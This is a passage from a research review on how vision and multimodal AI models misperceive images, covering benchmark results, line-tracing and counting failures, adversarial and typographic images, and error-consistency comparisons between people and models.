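of the families. It actually passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must be bunched together. They probably lie in roughly a tenth of the families, where it was wrong about a quarter of the time. However, each of the top five models solved every family on at least some attempts, so none of the families was simply beyond them.

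The exam measures consistency, not confidence. If a model answers "four" on three attempts and "five" on the next, it is splitting its probability between them, and neither answer is near-certain as AlexNet's "starfish" was. A user who asks only once can't see this split, because the wrong answer may be worded the same way as the right one.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Since 58% of the questions have images, a question with an image produced about twice as many wrong answers as a text question. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual mistakes than with mistakes involving text and symbols.

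### What a picture implies

A second test from the same autumn produced a far wider gap between people and models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on things that a picture or silent video clip implies but doesn't show. The tasks include judging whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars and working out the hidden label on a beaker from its neighbours, whose numbers rise in equal steps. People solved 93.1% of the 522 tasks, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 53.6%.

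On the 288 tasks with still images, the figures were 94.1% and 55.6%. When the researchers removed the image, GPT-6 Astra solved 2.4% of those tasks, so it could rarely guess the answer from the wording.

Most of these failures are not misclassifications. Guo and colleagues wanted to test inference rather than eyesight, so they removed any task whose answer would become obvious from an enlarged view of part of the picture. They also kept a task only if all its reviewers agreed on the answer, which helps to explain the high human score. But they chose tasks based on reviewers' judgements, whereas Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models got wrong. A 40-point gap is much too large to attribute to the choice of tasks alone.

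Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception (such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faced), 41% to a failure to infer something hidden or unstated, and 5% to faulty logic. In 20% of the failures, the model misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. These errors are the most similar to those of older classifiers, but they were most common in questions about social roles, where the model may have misjudged who was in charge rather than what something was.

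Scores on this test are rising quickly with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 27.2% of the image tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 51.3%. On a subset of 388 tasks, running Claude Opus 5 inside an agent program, which let it zoom in and re-examine a picture over many steps, raised its score from 30.8% to 51.3%. GPT-6 Astra, run the same way, had the highest score, 59.3%.

The second look reduced some kinds of mistake more than others. Across the four combinations of model and program, failures from a missed clue fell from 154 to 110, and those from a misidentified object or role fell from 181 to 147. But the models mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in space about as often as before (101 times, compared with 102). Guo and colleagues suggest that zooming can't recover depth that a flat image has lost. That can't be the whole explanation, because people judged depth from the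 same flat images.

### Following a line

Some of the clearest failures occur when models have to follow a line. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew circuit diagrams in which all the wires had the same colour and none crossed or overlapped. The model had to follow one wire from a numbered port, list the coloured dots along it, and name the component at the other end. Gemini 3 Flash traced 76.7% of the wires correctly, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of the failures, depending on the model, it started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one.

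To study the jumps, the researchers drew pictures of a single spiral with eight dots, each a different colour, and asked for the colours in order. They kept the line the same length but wound it more tightly in some pictures, so that neighbouring turns were closer together. The table gives the percentage of spirals each viewer traced without a mistake. The last column shows how often two runs gave the same wrong answer when both failed on an image.

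| Viewer | Loose spiral | Medium | Tight | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99.4% | 98.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% | 46.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% | 41.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0% | 0% | 59.7% |

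The ten people in the experiment needed 11.3 seconds on average for a tight spiral, so the task is easy but takes more than a glance. The models in the table had to answer without any written reasoning. They are also all older than the leaders on Humanity's First Exam, so their results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra does as badly. But the large share of position, direction and path errors on that exam suggests that newer models still have the problem.

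### Are the mistakes random slips?

When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time. Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so runs that failed independently and without any pattern would almost never match. Much of the repetition must come from the jumps, because a model that leaves the line at the same place and continues along the next turn will list the same colours each time.

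The match rate also gives a rough idea of how strongly a model leans towards its wrong answer. Suppose that, among a model's failures on one image, wrong answer $i$ has probability $q_i$. Two failed runs match with probability

$$\sum_i q_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i q_i$$

because the probabilities sum to one. Averaged over images, GPT-5.4's most common wrong list therefore made up at least 46.5% of its failures, and GLM-4.6V's at least 74.3%. This isn't the same as a confidence score, since it leaves out the runs in which the model was right. It also depends on how much randomness each company's default settings allow, and less randomness means more repetition.

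The runs also tended to fail on the same images. Hong and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and got values from 0.64 to 0.96. Some of the agreement comes from mixing loose and tight spirals, since every model did better on the loose ones, so the repeated wrong lists are better evidence that the errors are systematic.

Different models share weaknesses too. Guo and colleagues found that when at least five models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Some agreement is expected, because many of the tasks depend on a single judgment. If a question asks whether a sofa will fit through a door, most wrong answers will be mistakes about size. Models that failed for the same reason also didn't necessarily give the same answer.

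### Does the image encoder lose the detail?

If a multimodal model's image encoder drops a detail, the language model can't recover it by reasoning about the encoder's output. This would explain why longer reasoning does so little to fix visual mistakes.

Hong and colleagues looked for such a loss inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They showed it a line with coloured dots, either alone or with one or two other lines close by. Its tracing accuracy was 100% with no neighbours, 98% with one and 28% with two. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict a single fact from the model's internal numbers. One probe was trained to predict the colour of the current dot and another the colour of the next dot on the line, both using only the numbers for the patch that contained the current dot.

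The first probe was always right. At its best encoder layer, the second was right 57.0% of the time with no neighbouring lines, 48.4% with one and 36.6% with two. So the numbers for a patch preserve its contents, but they hold less information about where the line goes next as neighbouring lines are added.

This doesn't prove that the encoder discards the path. The model traced the lone line perfectly even though the probe was right only 57% of the time, so it must have got the information from other patches or in a form that a simple probe can't read. Similarly, when the researchers let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, its accuracy on tight spirals rose by 55.5 percentage points. Unless it processed the image again while reasoning, its encoder had kept enough detail to solve many of the spirals it had failed without reasoning.

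Most of the other models gained little from reasoning. On tight spirals, they often stopped describing the line and tried to rebuild the spiral from geometry, estimating its centre and sorting the dots by their distance from it. GPT-5.4 also broke the spiral into rings, and used almost seven times as many tokens on the tight spirals as on the loose ones. Telling the models to follow the line step by step didn't help much. When asked how to trace a spiral, they described nearly the same procedure that a person had written, but they couldn't carry it out reliably.

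A few simpler explanations don't fit. Doubling the image resolution didn't substantially improve performance. Replacing the neighbouring lines with other shapes removed most of the difficulty, so clutter in general isn't to blame. Larger image encoders lost the path about as badly as smaller ones in the two model families compared, though the largest encoder had only 545 million parameters.

Psychologists have found that people trace a curve by gradually moving their attention along it, and do worse when other lines run nearby. An image encoder has no obvious equivalent of this process. Researchers gave a similar explanation for why networks struggle with objects in unusual poses.

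### When expectation overrides the picture

Models also make mistakes because they know what a subject normally looks like. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. The leading models of the time averaged about 17% accuracy and typically gave the number that was correct for the unaltered version. Telling them to check their answer or to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

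A model in this situation can draw on the picture, which it may encode poorly, and on a huge amount of training text in which dogs have four legs. Since the text is nearly always right about ordinary photographs, training does little to teach a model to count the legs it sees. People have the same expectations, but they can easily look again and count.

Hong and colleagues saw something similar on metro maps, where models eliminated station names from a list of candidates instead of following the coloured line from station to station.

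The 17% figure shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The top models on Humanity's First Exam make few mistakes on any type of question, including counting. But the exam's published counting example, which involves mugs without steam, has no familiar answer to mislead a model, so a high score on the exam isn't evidence that familiar answers no longer mislead models.

### When written words override the object

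In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on a green apple. CLIP had correctly classified the apple as a Granny Smith without the paper, but with the paper attached it chose "iPod" with more than 99% confidence. This is the clearest example in this section of a confident error in the old sense, because the label is absurd, the probability is near one, and a child could name the object.

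The cause is probably CLIP's training captions, which often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the brand on a box or the name on a shop. Reading those words therefore helped CLIP find the right caption. Goh and colleagues also found individual units in the network that responded to both a thing and its written name. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider". A unit of this kind for iPods would also respond to an apple with "iPod" written on it, so the label would count as evidence of an iPod.

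Unlike CLIP, a multimodal model can answer that the image shows an apple with a paper label, so the original trick is a much easier test for it. However, many multimodal models use CLIP or a similar model as their image encoder, so they may inherit the confusion when a question leaves less room for explanation. An Vo and colleagues found a related effect in 2025, when writing "Adidas" on the altered logo made the models' counting even worse. Neither result is strong evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are far better at reading and describing scenes than the models tested.

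### Old errors and new ones

The leading models now rarely misname the main things in a clear photograph. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film scenes with complicated social situations. A 2017 captioning model described a boy getting an injection from a nurse as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A 2024 version of GPT-4 described the injection and the boy's energetic reaction.

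The five multimodal models in that comparison almost never missed an important object, misnamed one or described one that wasn't there. The test was easy in one respect, because it asked for a single sentence about what was happening and told the models to leave out irrelevant objects. A model could therefore describe a dinner party well without, for example, knowing how many glasses were on the table.

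Smaller models still have trouble with less familiar things. In one example from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), an open model mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, for the Forbidden City in Beijing, the kind of classification error a tourist might make. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but wrongly placed its native range on the East Coast of North America, which isn't a visual error.

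The newer mistakes resemble those of the old classifiers in some ways. ResNet-50 could identify parts of an animal but did badly when the answer depended on how the parts fitted together. Similarly, a model that jumps between wires picks out the pieces but loses the connections between them. A network that reports a shovel because the image shows snow and a model that counts four legs because the image shows a dog both rely on what usually goes together. A closer view of the relevant part of the image often helps both old and new models.

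But these failures differ greatly from those of the old classifiers. Labeling images was the old classifiers' only task, and they often failed at it on a photograph of a single object, sometimes with near-certain confidence in an unrelated label. Today's best models usually name the object correctly but get its number, position or connections wrong. Apart from the iPod apple, none of these experiments measured confidence, so they show that models fail on easy images but not that they do so with near-certainty. The new errors are also harder to notice. Anyone who glances at a photograph of a stingray can tell that "volcano" is wrong, but a user has to count the mugs without steam to find out that there are four and not five.

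## Do models and people fail on the same images?

Accuracy measures how many mistakes an observer makes but not which images the mistakes fall on. Two observers who each get 90% of a set of photographs right may fail on the same dark, half-hidden objects or on entirely different pictures.

Researchers usually compare mistakes using a measure called error consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters.

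### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two observers, who may be people or models, label the same images. Their observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

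The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second that both are wrong. Error consistency, written $\kappa$, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap only as much as they would by chance.

For example, suppose two observers each get 900 of 1,000 images right. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images, or 820. If 40 of each observer's 100 errors are on the same images, both are right on 840 images and both are wrong on 40, so they agree on 880 and κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If they share only 10 errors, they agree on 820 images, the number expected by chance, and κ is 0.

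Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of results, right or wrong, that the second would copy from the first if it produced the rest independently. In the example, copying a third of the results gives about 33 shared errors, and chance adds about 7 more.

The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person labels a cat "dog" and a model labels it "truck", that counts as agreement because both are wrong. It also ignores confidence, so a hesitant error counts the same as one made with 99% confidence.

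### CNNs that failed alike

The 2020 experiments compared people with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images, where only the shape counted as correct, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.080 between people and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network.

The networks agreed with each other far more than with people. On line drawings, κ reached 0.793 for two CNNs with different designs. This was also true of CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, whose κ on the cue-conflict images was 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people.

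*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison, with 17 sets of unusual images, 85,120 judgements from 90 people, and the 52 networks that Wichmann and Geirhos later discussed in their review. The networks' low average agreement with people combines two different patterns.

On 12 of the sets, including noisy, rotated and low-contrast pictures, more accurate models did not make errors more like people's. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), the agreement between model and human errors (κ) rose almost in step with accuracy. On the sketches, the errors of a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images, including CLIP, agreed more with people's errors than with those of standard networks.

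### Six distortions that models had not seen

Training sets with billions of web images already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a good score on such pictures no longer shows that a model trained on them can handle new distortions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, producing more than 130,000 test images.

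Nineteen people made 11,400 judgements in a laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and another 2 seconds to click on a category, and they earned a bonus for doing well. The 2021 experiments had shown each image for only 200 milliseconds, so people had a much better chance of choosing the right category in this one.

The researchers tested 58 vision models on the full set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. The table compares the best model with the best person. Its last two columns give the accuracy of one large vision transformer before and after extra training on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions.

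| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best model and best person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | Similar | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | Horizontal strips and colours shift out of place | Similar | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes replace the details | Similar, but people ahead at full strength | 51.2% | 93.6% |
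| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover parts of it | Model far ahead | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | Model far ahead | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter or darker | Model far ahead | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The best model may differ from row to row, so no single model necessarily achieved all of these results. Still, a few years earlier people had easily beaten every model on images outside the training data. The gains from extra training show that most of the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified, though a network may find it in features that people don't use.

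Although the models were highly accurate, κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to about 0.4, similar to the range for older models on other images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models reach superhuman accuracy by using different strategies from people, probably including using background pixels.

That may be true, but they did not test which parts of the images the models relied on. A κ of 0.4 is also not especially low, since people agreed with each other at only 0.33 on the cue-conflict images.

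A large difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go, as Klein and colleagues stress. Suppose a person gets 50% of the images right, a model gets 90% right, and the person misses every image the model misses. None of the model's errors is strange, but the two agree on only 60% of the images. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is only 0.2. On three of the six distortions, the best models were far more accurate than people, so some of the low κ values may reflect images that the models got right and people got wrong.

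### Matching the difficulty for people

The settings of a blur filter and a noise filter don't show whether a blurred image and a noisy one are equally hard for people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) puts 14 kinds of distortion on one scale based on human accuracy, using the images and human answers from 2021.

They first converted each accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out scores near 100%. The difficulty of a distortion is then

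$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ is the average for the distorted images, $\bar{l}_u$ the average for undistorted ones, and $s_u$ the standard deviation of the undistorted scores. For instance, an accuracy of 90% has log-odds of 2.2 and one of 70% has 0.85. If the undistorted scores average 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a distortion that lowers accuracy to 70% has a Δ of −4.5. The more negative the number, the harder the images are for people.

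The pictures fell into four groups by score, from almost undistorted ones to ones on which people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with models because people who are guessing have no common pattern of errors for a model to match.

One study tested 31 models and measured both κ and how often a model and a person gave the same wrong label. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models (versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP) came closest most consistently. CNNs were closer to people than vision transformers were on moderately difficult images, but vision transformers were closer on very difficult ones, where the CNNs' κ fell almost to zero under blur and noise.

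The cause of these differences is uncertain. The vision-language models had trained on far more images than most of the others, so their advantage may come from the amount of data rather than from language. The group of transformers also included EfficientNet, a CNN.

On moderately difficult images, people often chose the same wrong label, as if the distortion had suggested a particular object. Models made some of the same mistakes. On the hardest usable images, people still tended to get the same ones wrong, but their wrong answers varied more.

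### Silhouettes and the newest models

None of those 31 models was a current multimodal model. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested whether 45 models, including 23 from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, group visual elements as people do. Psychologists call the rules of this grouping Gestalt principles. One of them, closure, is that people see a whole shape even when parts of it are missing.

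To test closure, the models had to name the object in each of 80 solid black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier experiment. The table shows some of the results.

| Viewer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
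| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, and 30 of those had a lower κ with people than people had with each other. The other four (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro) matched or exceeded the human figure, so models can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other, at least on silhouettes.

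κ between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The most typical person in the group had a κ of 0.616 with the rest, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, so scores this high don't make a model more human than people.

The differences between models are less certain than they look in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 got 62 silhouettes right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 63. Each made fewer than 20 mistakes, so a few images can change κ a lot. Still, these results don't suggest that newer versions of a model steadily become more like people.

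The other tasks were picking the odd one out of three colours, picking the odd one out of three objects, and counting the colours in a chart. The models that did best on one task were often unremarkable on another. So a model that resembles people on silhouettes may not resemble them in general.

### Blurring the input

Imagen, a network that generates pictures from text, once had the highest κ with people when researchers used it as a classifier. One theory was that learning to generate images makes a network see more as people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler possible explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, removing fine detail.

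To test this, they blurred the 2021 test images and had OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classify them without retraining the model. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing more than half of the gap to the 0.43 between people. Its shape bias also rose, and most of the other models they tried moved closer to people too.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the result to how people see an image shown for only 200 milliseconds. In such a short time, human vision is much less sensitive to fine detail than to large shapes. The blur that worked best roughly matched this loss of sensitivity, and a filter built from measurements of human vision gave almost the same κ (0.365). On this account, much of the disagreement arose because the model received detail that people did not see, which is a shallower difference than recognising objects in a different way.

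The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Equal accuracy makes a high κ easier to reach, but it can't fully explain the result, because Imagen was right on 71% of the images and its κ was only 0.31.

A higher κ doesn't necessarily mean fewer strange mistakes, however. When a model and a person disagree, either only the person is right or only the model is. The difference between these two shares equals the difference in accuracy, so the share of images that only the person gets right is

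$$\frac{(1 - c_{obs}) + p_{person} - p_{model}}{2}$$

The accuracies and κ values that Wolff and colleagues report are enough for a rough estimate of this share, which the last column gives.

| Viewer | Accuracy | κ with people | Viewer wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 72% | 0.43 | 11% |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 80% | 0.26 | 10% |
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 0.28 | 11% |
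| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 0.37 | 13% |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 | 15% |

By this estimate, among the images that one person got right, the unblurred OpenCLIP missed about as many as a second person did. Its κ was lower mainly because it recognised more of the images that people missed. Blurring made its errors overlap more with people's but did not make it more reliable, because it also added errors, including some on images that a given person got right.

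The averages combine easy and hard images, which the estimate treats as a single set. The estimate also applies only to people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. With more time, people would probably get more images right and so share fewer of the models' errors.

### Why κ works badly on easy images

Error consistency (κ) is informative only when both people and models make errors. If a person classifies every image correctly, κ is 0 whether the model misses one image in a thousand or half of them. The measure is therefore least useful for the images this report covers, which people recognize correctly at a glance. All the main results come from distorted or stripped-down images that people often get wrong.

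In the 2020 experiments on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate CNNs agreed less with people about which images were hard. This fits the idea that as networks improve, their remaining mistakes become less like human ones. But the human answers came from only two people, and people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, so the result is based on very few errors.

Estimates of κ are also imprecise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 comparison. They recommend at least 1,000 judgements per observer and an accuracy of about 75%. Participants in the LAION-C experiment averaged 600 judgements each, and the silhouette test had only 80 images.

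A recalculation of the 2021 results with confidence intervals still showed that people clearly agreed more with each other than with the models. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second in agreement with people. The gap between people and the models of that period is therefore well established, but small differences between models mean little.

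### Do the errors come from the networks or their training?

The high agreement among CNNs from the 2010s shows that they had a common set of errors, which people didn't share. If these errors came from the way artificial networks work, they should persist in later models, but if they came from ImageNet, training on different images should change them.

Geirhos and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They reasoned that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training set but not in general. Two copies of one network trained on different images should then agree less than two different networks trained on the same images. To test this, they compared two copies of one network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its stylised version, with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ImageNet. The two copies agreed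 less than the ResNet-50 and the VGG-16 did, as predicted.

Results from large models trained on web images also suggest that training data affects how closely a model's errors match people's. SWSL, a standard CNN trained on 940 million images, was among the models that agreed most with people on sketches. However, a larger training set isn't always enough. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images and was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were still unlike theirs.

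CLIP's similarity to people is also hard to trace to a single cause. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this made it no better at handling distorted images. They also trained a ResNet-50 with CLIP's method, which uses captions, and it did poorly on such images. The method seems to work well only with a suitable model design.

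These findings are evidence against a fixed set of non-human errors that every network must make. They don't rule out that each new generation of models has its own set, which would be just as troublesome for users. However, a model whose errors differ from a person's can be useful for that person to work with.

To find out, researchers would need to give successive models the same clear photographs, chosen without regard to any model's failures, and record which errors recur and how confident the models are in them. The closest evidence comes from 68 ImageNet photographs that several strong models had got badly wrong. A newer model avoided most of those errors. But because reviewers had picked the photographs on which older models failed, the test could not reveal any new errors the newer model might make.

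## Can people see what the model sees in these images?

Error consistency doesn't show whether a person could make sense of a model's wrong answer. People can see why AlexNet labelled one pattern "baseball" once they know the label. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out such labels for themselves.

### Guessing the machine's label

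Eight online experiments included 1,800 people. In most of them, the instructions described a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and participants guessed which answer it had given.

The first experiment used 48 of the regular CPPN patterns that AlexNet had labelled as objects. People saw each image with AlexNet's label and another label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and chose it more often than the random label for 45 of the 48 images.

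People in the first experiment might only have been matching colours, for example by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob. The second experiment therefore offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People agreed with AlexNet's first choice less often than before, but still more often than chance. In the third, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and in a variant they were asked "What is this?" instead of a question about a machine.

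The other experiments used television static, handwritten digits altered to make LeNet misread them, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and 3D objects with altered surfaces. In every experiment, more than 80% of people matched the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and CNNs rely on some of the same features, and that human intuition is a good guide to how a machine will misclassify an image.

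### How strong is the agreement?

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that "above chance" is a very low bar. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly will match the network on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched on two or more images as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who matched on exactly one. For a blind guesser, the probability of $k$ matches is

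$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 37% for exactly one match and 26% for two or more. By that count, about 45% of people who could not see the images would agree with the network.

The table compares the share of people above chance, as Zhou and Firestone reported it, with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

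| Images | People chose between | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns | Network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN patterns | Network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
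| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on half or more of the images. Much of the agreement came from a few images, such as the "chainlink fence", which does look like a chainlink fence. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images.

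The remaining agreement is still well above chance. When people guessed the network's label, their most popular choice matched it for a quarter of the images, compared with about one in 48 for random choices. People can evidently find something in many of these patterns that fits the label.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by superficial features such as colour and curvature. They offered people four labels for each of ten of the patterns. AlexNet had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", for example, so people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which all fit an orange curve. People agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

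This test was deliberately hard, because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye and could choose ones that fit the image as well as the network's label did. But the network was choosing among those same labels and hundreds of others, and it was still more than 99% confident in "volcano". The orange curve let people narrow down the possibilities but not settle on one.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. The 2015 search had produced five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, though the network was equally confident in both.

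They also made new static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently. Participants saw three of these at a time, next to real photographs of the object the network had named in one of them, and had to pick the image that matched. Participants did no better than chance overall, and no image had agreement significantly above chance. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement for all eight of their static images, but some of those contained a small object-like shape near the centre.

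The original result therefore shows that some fooling images are meaningful to people. But most of the gap between people and networks remains, because people rarely come up with the network's label unless they are given labels to choose from, and some images that networks label confidently give people no clues about what the label is.

### A classifier can't answer "it looks like static"

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that many comparisons are unfair because people and machines take the test under different conditions. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float unsupported,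 which suggests they know something about gravity, so they may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

The fixed list of labels puts classifiers at a similar disadvantage. A person looking at one of the fooling images can describe black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, but the closest label available to AlexNet may be "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier can register the resemblance only by outputting the label "dog".

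This explains why a classifier names an object when a person would say "it looks like static", but it is weaker at explaining the classifier's near-certainty. Firestone suggests that a person could also be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available without believing that the image shows one. That may be true of the crossword puzzle, but people given four plausible labels for the orange curve and similar patterns did little better than chance.

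Zhou and Firestone also suggest that softmax exaggerates the difference. If we treated their participants' choices as votes and put the totals through softmax, the winning label might get a very high probability too. But the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. With two labels and one point per vote, a five-vote lead would give the winner more than 99%, even though a lead that small among 200 people could easily be due to chance.

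Firestone recommends imposing human limits on machines or machine limits on people, and sometimes giving each a version of the task that suits it. In one experiment, people could recognise an object in smaller and smaller crops of a photograph until the crops reached a critical size, when their accuracy dropped sharply. The accuracy of CNNs declined only gradually on these crops, which had been chosen using people's responses. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, chose crops using a network's responses instead, the network's accuracy also dropped sharply. This suggests that the apparent difference between people and CNNs came at least partly from how the crops were chosen.

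Fairer tests can also confirm that people and models differ. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two simple shapes are the same. The nine CNNs in one study were at or near chance, and on one such problem the best of them was still near chance after a million training examples, whereas people needed about six. Eyesight and a restricted list of labels can't explain this, since the shapes were plain and the only answers were "same" and "different". Funke and colleagues found that networks might not need feedback connections to solve visual reasoning problems like this, although some researchers had thought they would.

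Researchers have since applied the distinction to language models, for example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). It is also useful for multimodal models. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted far fewer black or irrelevant pictures when the prompt made it classify the picture first, so many of its failures were failures of performance. A multimodal model can also write "this looks like static", so if it reports a starfish instead, the error can't be explained by having to choose from a long list of object names.

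### Changes aimed at machines also sway people slightly

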